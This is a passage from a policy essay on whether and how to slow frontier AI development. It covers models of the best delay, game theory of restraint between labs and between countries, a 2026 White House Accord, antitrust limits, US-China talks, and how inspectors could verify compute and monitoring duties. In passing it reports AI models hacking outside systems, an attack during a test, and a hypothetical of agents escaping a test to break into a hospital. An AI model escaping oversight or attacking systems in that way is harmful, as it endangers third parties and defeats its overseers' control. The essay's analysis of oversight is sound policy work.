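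| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. The longest waits therefore make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow.

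The answers depend heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended people's average remaining life to 1,400 years, the best wait would be eight months for an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. With an average of 60 years instead, the same formula gives almost 11 years.

The formula also exaggerates the deaths during a short delay because it spreads people's risk of death evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With a more realistic death rate, the best wait in the same case would be several years.

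Counting future generations changes the answer even more, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay would only postpone their benefits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with the risk that some other disaster ends civilization first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the percentage by which the chance of a safe launch grows each year exceeds the yearly chance of the other disaster. If that yearly chance were 0.1% (an invented figure), and the same 20% initial launch risk fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 29 years. Bostrom leaves this wider perspective for later work and says that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

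Bostrom suggests moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers would learn fastest with the real system to study. In one scenario with a 20% initial risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The scenario assumes that safety work during the pause roughly halves the risk, so the launch would still carry about a 10% chance of killing everyone.

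This advice works only if the main danger comes after the pause. The attack on Hugging Face came during a test, before any release. Rushing to build a much more capable system could cause that kind of danger sooner.

### A break-even calculation

Much of the disagreement comes down to two numbers, how much risk a delay removes and what each year of it costs. The following figures are invented. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 4%, and each year of delay costs 0.5% of what the disaster would destroy. The delay then pays for itself if it lasts no longer than

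(5% − 4%) / 0.5% = 2 years

If researchers need three years to achieve that reduction, the delay isn't worth it. The table varies the inputs. The two rows about deaths assume that the disaster would kill everyone, and they count only lives.

| Assumption | Risk removed (percentage points) | Cost per year of delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.5% | 2 years |
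| Safety research achieves a tenth as much | 0.1 | 0.5% | 10 weeks |
| Risk falls from 20% to 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 20 years |
| Better AI would have prevented every death | 1 | 0.75% | 16 months |
| Better AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths | 1 | 0.075% | 13 years |
| Delay covers only high-risk uses | 0.8 | 0.1% | 8 years |

Reasonable people could hold any of these assumptions, so they could agree on the method and still disagree about whether to wait 10 weeks or 20 years. A pause may also have harmful side effects. Bostrom warns, for example, that exempting national security could push AI work into the military. If part of the risk returns when a pause ends and developers suddenly use the compute they have built up, only the lasting reduction in risk should count as a benefit.

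The last row assumes that high-risk uses provide a fifth of AI's benefits, and that delaying only those uses achieves four-fifths of the reduction in risk. Under such a policy, the office firm could upgrade its agent to read invoices better but would have to wait before letting it add new suppliers. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar policy called a regulatory sandbox, which bars the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and leaves the rest free to use it. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation when companies ignore part of the harm they might cause, though regulators need to know roughly which industries are dangerous.

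A narrow delay is better value than a general one if its share of the risk reduction is larger than its share of the cost. This condition may not hold when the danger lies in the model itself. If someone could steal the model and use it for anything, delaying only its high-risk uses might achieve just a tenth of the general delay's risk reduction. The longest worthwhile narrow delay would then be one year (0.1 / 0.1), half as long as the longest worthwhile general delay.

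This tradeoff is especially hard to judge for automated AI research. Customers would keep their current models during a delay, but the delay would still postpone many of the same benefits as a general slowdown, because companies would use automated research to build the models that might later cure diseases.

The best delay is also usually shorter than the longest one that does no net harm. Suppose each year of delay does as much harm as 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the first year removes 0.7 points of risk and the second removes 0.3, a two-year delay does as much harm as good, while stopping after one year leaves a net gain of 0.2 points. A government could therefore approve a slowdown for a few months at a time and extend it only if researchers had used the last few months well.

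## Whether restraint can hold among competing companies and countries

Even a worthwhile slowdown may fail if only some developers join it. A company that slows down alone loses sales, and a rival that keeps going may cancel most of the safety benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which promises alone do not secure cooperation. In a similar game, the stag hunt, a credible promise can be enough to secure it.

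### Two games

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to hold back or continue. The table gives A's payoff in invented units, and B faces the same numbers.

| A's choice | If B holds back | If B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Continue (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Continue (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets one unit more by continuing than by holding back, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

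The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Here A prefers to hold back if B does too. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore hold back if *p* is above one half. Below that, both may continue only because neither trusts the other to hold back.

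Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals. If a company or country needs all five of its rivals to hold back, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%.

The two games differ only in how much a company values being alone in front. A company that expects to dominate the market may value that at 4, while one that fears losing control of its own model will value it less. Good evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

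### How inspections and penalties change the outcome

An enforced agreement can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, a company does better by holding back when

*qF* > 1

because 1 is what it gains by cheating. With an 80% chance of detection and a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 1.6, so cheating doesn't pay. If inspectors catch only 30% of violations, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 and cheating pays again. The penalty would then have to exceed 3.3, which is more than a company gets when everyone holds back.

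Rivals can also punish a cheat by racing again themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests that once companies all trust the same risk assessments, their situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma played repeatedly, in which they can ease off step by step. Suppose A and B choose again every month, and the contest has a probability *d* of lasting another month. A cheats for *k* months before B notices and starts racing for good. A gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 3 for holding back. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

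*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/3

If *d* is 90%, B has ten months to notice. If *d* is 70%, because someone may soon build a system that settles the contest, B has three months. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as a decisive breakthrough gets closer. The AI Futures Project itself calls such an arrangement very fragile, since any one company could cause all the others to start racing again.

### Which game the AI companies are playing

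On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Their agreement fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would praise restraint because it gains whenever its rivals slow down.

Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer, and Anthropic later postponed its next model. Neither had any guarantee that rivals would do the same, and in a strict prisoner's dilemma neither would have done so. But the delays were short, and each company may have benefited from its own, for instance by avoiding another break-in. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because even in a stag hunt a company continues development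 if it expects the others to.

Short delays among the leading American companies therefore look somewhat more like a stag hunt. Nobody has tested whether a company would accept a delay so long that it lost first place. A single large developer that values winning above everything else could also restart the race.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

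1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

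The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord would not change a prisoner's dilemma, because it sets no penalties and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may build. It could help in a stag hunt if each company could see the others' audit results. But auditors report to the audited company's board, so rivals get no reassurance unless the company publishes the results.

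The accord also relies on executives to act on bad news. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but only if someone had passed them on to the committee.

### What competition law allows

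Companies in a stag hunt need to reassure each other, but competition law restricts the agreements that would most obviously do this. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to those that limit output. If two vendors of payment agents agreed to hold back their next versions for a year, the office firm would keep paying the same subscription but wait longer for a better product, and it couldn't switch to a faster competitor.

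An agreement among competing companies to slow or pause deployment may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

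On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers cite the employees' letter from July and the executives' public replies to Amodei. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lawyer argues that private deals between AI companies would make AI more dangerous.

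Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal. But the lawsuit may make executives more cautious about saying they would slow down if others did, and in a stag hunt, that is the assurance companies most need from their rivals.

According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had already asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss certain safety matters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. That is true of measures each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators and publishing the evaluators' findings. But a shared limit on the pace of development is much safer legally if the government imposes it. The subscribers don't object to companies asking for regulation, and a law could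 also impose penalties, which a voluntary agreement lacks.

### Whether slowing down would let China win

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Trump as saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His statement describes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which leading alone is worth more than any agreement. Amodei wants a slowdown, but he also wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. According to Axios, Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap.

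The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. This implies that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. A US slowdown would reduce the lead more gradually than a halt. If American companies ran at half speed and Chinese companies did not slow at all, a six-month lead would last a year.

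The AI Futures Project also argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Meanwhile, American companies could improve their security, which is still far too weak to keep out a determined foreign government. If they race ahead without better security, China may steal their best models soon after they finish them. The argument about theft is sound, but the one-year figure is a judgment by people who favor pacing, and it leaves little room for error.

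#### How much China depends on American models

Much of the disagreement is about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering independently how to produce such answers.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models, which could make US limits on chip sales less effective.

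Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. If the US official is right, an American slowdown would also slow China considerably. If distillation is a minor factor, China would catch up sooner than the AI Futures Project expects.

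Distillation also affects which kind of restraint best protects the lead. Chinese developers can't easily distill a model that its owner keeps internal, so limiting public access would hold them back even if American research continued at full speed. But it wouldn't reduce the dangers of internal use. American companies also benefit from Chinese work. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese models.

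#### What the two governments have agreed

TechRadar reports that China first reacted publicly to the September proposals by calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei's essay had both called for cooperation and warned about a Chinese lead, so the reaction doesn't show that China would refuse a more equal agreement.

Less than two weeks later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence) where China wrote "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly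 said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Such a hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the hotline depends on each government reporting its own failures, so neither can use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a stronger model.

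Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment appears to limit how fast either country develops AI.

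Just before the summit, the United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new limits will test the two countries' improved relationship. Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The controls help preserve the lead that makes an American slowdown possible, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that proposals to pace AI development are another way to hold China back.

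### What inspectors could check

An agreement between rivals needs some way of checking chips, what the chips are doing, and what researchers are working on.

Large data centers are the easiest to find. They use enormous amounts of electricity and take months to build, so satellite images and power records can reveal them. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and inspectors could compare their sales records with the chips they count. The remaining problem is chips that nobody monitors, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". The project recommends acting now to keep their number small, since finding them later would be harder.

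Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Inspectors could attach network taps, which measure the data passing through its cables. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups. Network traffic is a less reliable sign of training when the model is learning by reinforcement, because it spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Taps could also expose customers' private data unless inspectors design them carefully.

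Software offers another check. A secure chip can sign a record of the program it is running, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about a calculation without revealing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would struggle to defeat these methods without physically tampering with their own machines. A government could tamper with those machines, or with the chips before delivery, so an international agreement would need stronger checks built into the hardware.

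Human inspectors can question staff and read research records. METR's team at Anthropic shows that this is practical when a company cooperates, but the United States and China would find it much harder to agree on inspectors. AI inspectors might help, because their operators can erase what the AI learned once an inspection ends, which would protect commercial secrets. But both countries would have to trust the same AI inspector.

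### Checking a pause, a pacing limit or a duty to monitor

The three kinds of rule require inspectors to answer different questions.

| Rule | What inspectors must find out | Hardest part | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause on training | Whether anyone is training a stronger model | Finding hidden chips | A model stronger than anyone else's |
| Pacing limit | How much compute goes to each kind of work, or which models do AI research | Telling forbidden research from permitted work | A head start |
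| Duty to monitor agents | Whether the company watches its agents and acts on alarms | Getting continuous access to internal records | Lower costs and fewer interruptions |

Inspectors have the simplest question to answer under a pause, but hidden chips also matter most under one. If training the next model takes 100,000 chips 90 days, a country that hid 20,000 equally efficient chips could do the same work in 450 days. During a two-year pause, it would have the world's strongest model for the last nine months. Under a pacing limit that let everyone train a new model every 180 days, its rivals would have finished two by the time its secret model was ready. A pacing limit can therefore tolerate more hidden compute than a pause can, although inspectors need to know much more about the work they can see.

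A duty to monitor agents offers the least reward for cheating, because skipping the monitoring saves computing power but does not give a company a new model. An inspector could stage a harmless violation, such as a fake invoice, and see whether anyone responded. But she would also have to check that the company wasn't running unmonitored agents elsewhere, and few governments would let a foreign inspector search their most sensitive systems.

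The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could enforce a slower pace at home almost immediately, using auditors inside the companies. Verification between countries is much less ready. If governments agreed to an international pause without preparing for it, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips to assure the others it had stopped. That would also interrupt harmless services, such as the office firm's payment agent.

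Preparation could make a much longer slowdown possible. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with the year or so that the United States could gain alone. But a long agreement would leave a larger overhang of unused chips if it collapsed. In its earlier plan *AI 2040*, the group proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this danger. Governments would rely on a threat to destroy computing power, whereas companies within one country could rely on courts and fines.

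### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to start with broader principles. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

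1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails resemble duties that some American developers already have or have accepted voluntarily, so they are the most realistic place to start. They could also build the trust and inspection skills that a later pacing agreement would need. The first guardrail is much more ambitious, because no inspector can yet confirm that a frontier model will do what people want. None of the four sets a speed limit or specifies consequences for a country that breaks the agreement.

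The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Britain presents itself as an honest broker. But the G20 can't force its members to comply, and Trump has said he opposes any robust regulation of AI.

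Burnham's government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting may help British companies avoid rules that their competitors don't face. But if every government waits for the others, they face the same stag hunt as the companies. Britain could pass a law on incident reporting and outside checks now, with little harm to its competitiveness, and give other countries a working example to copy.
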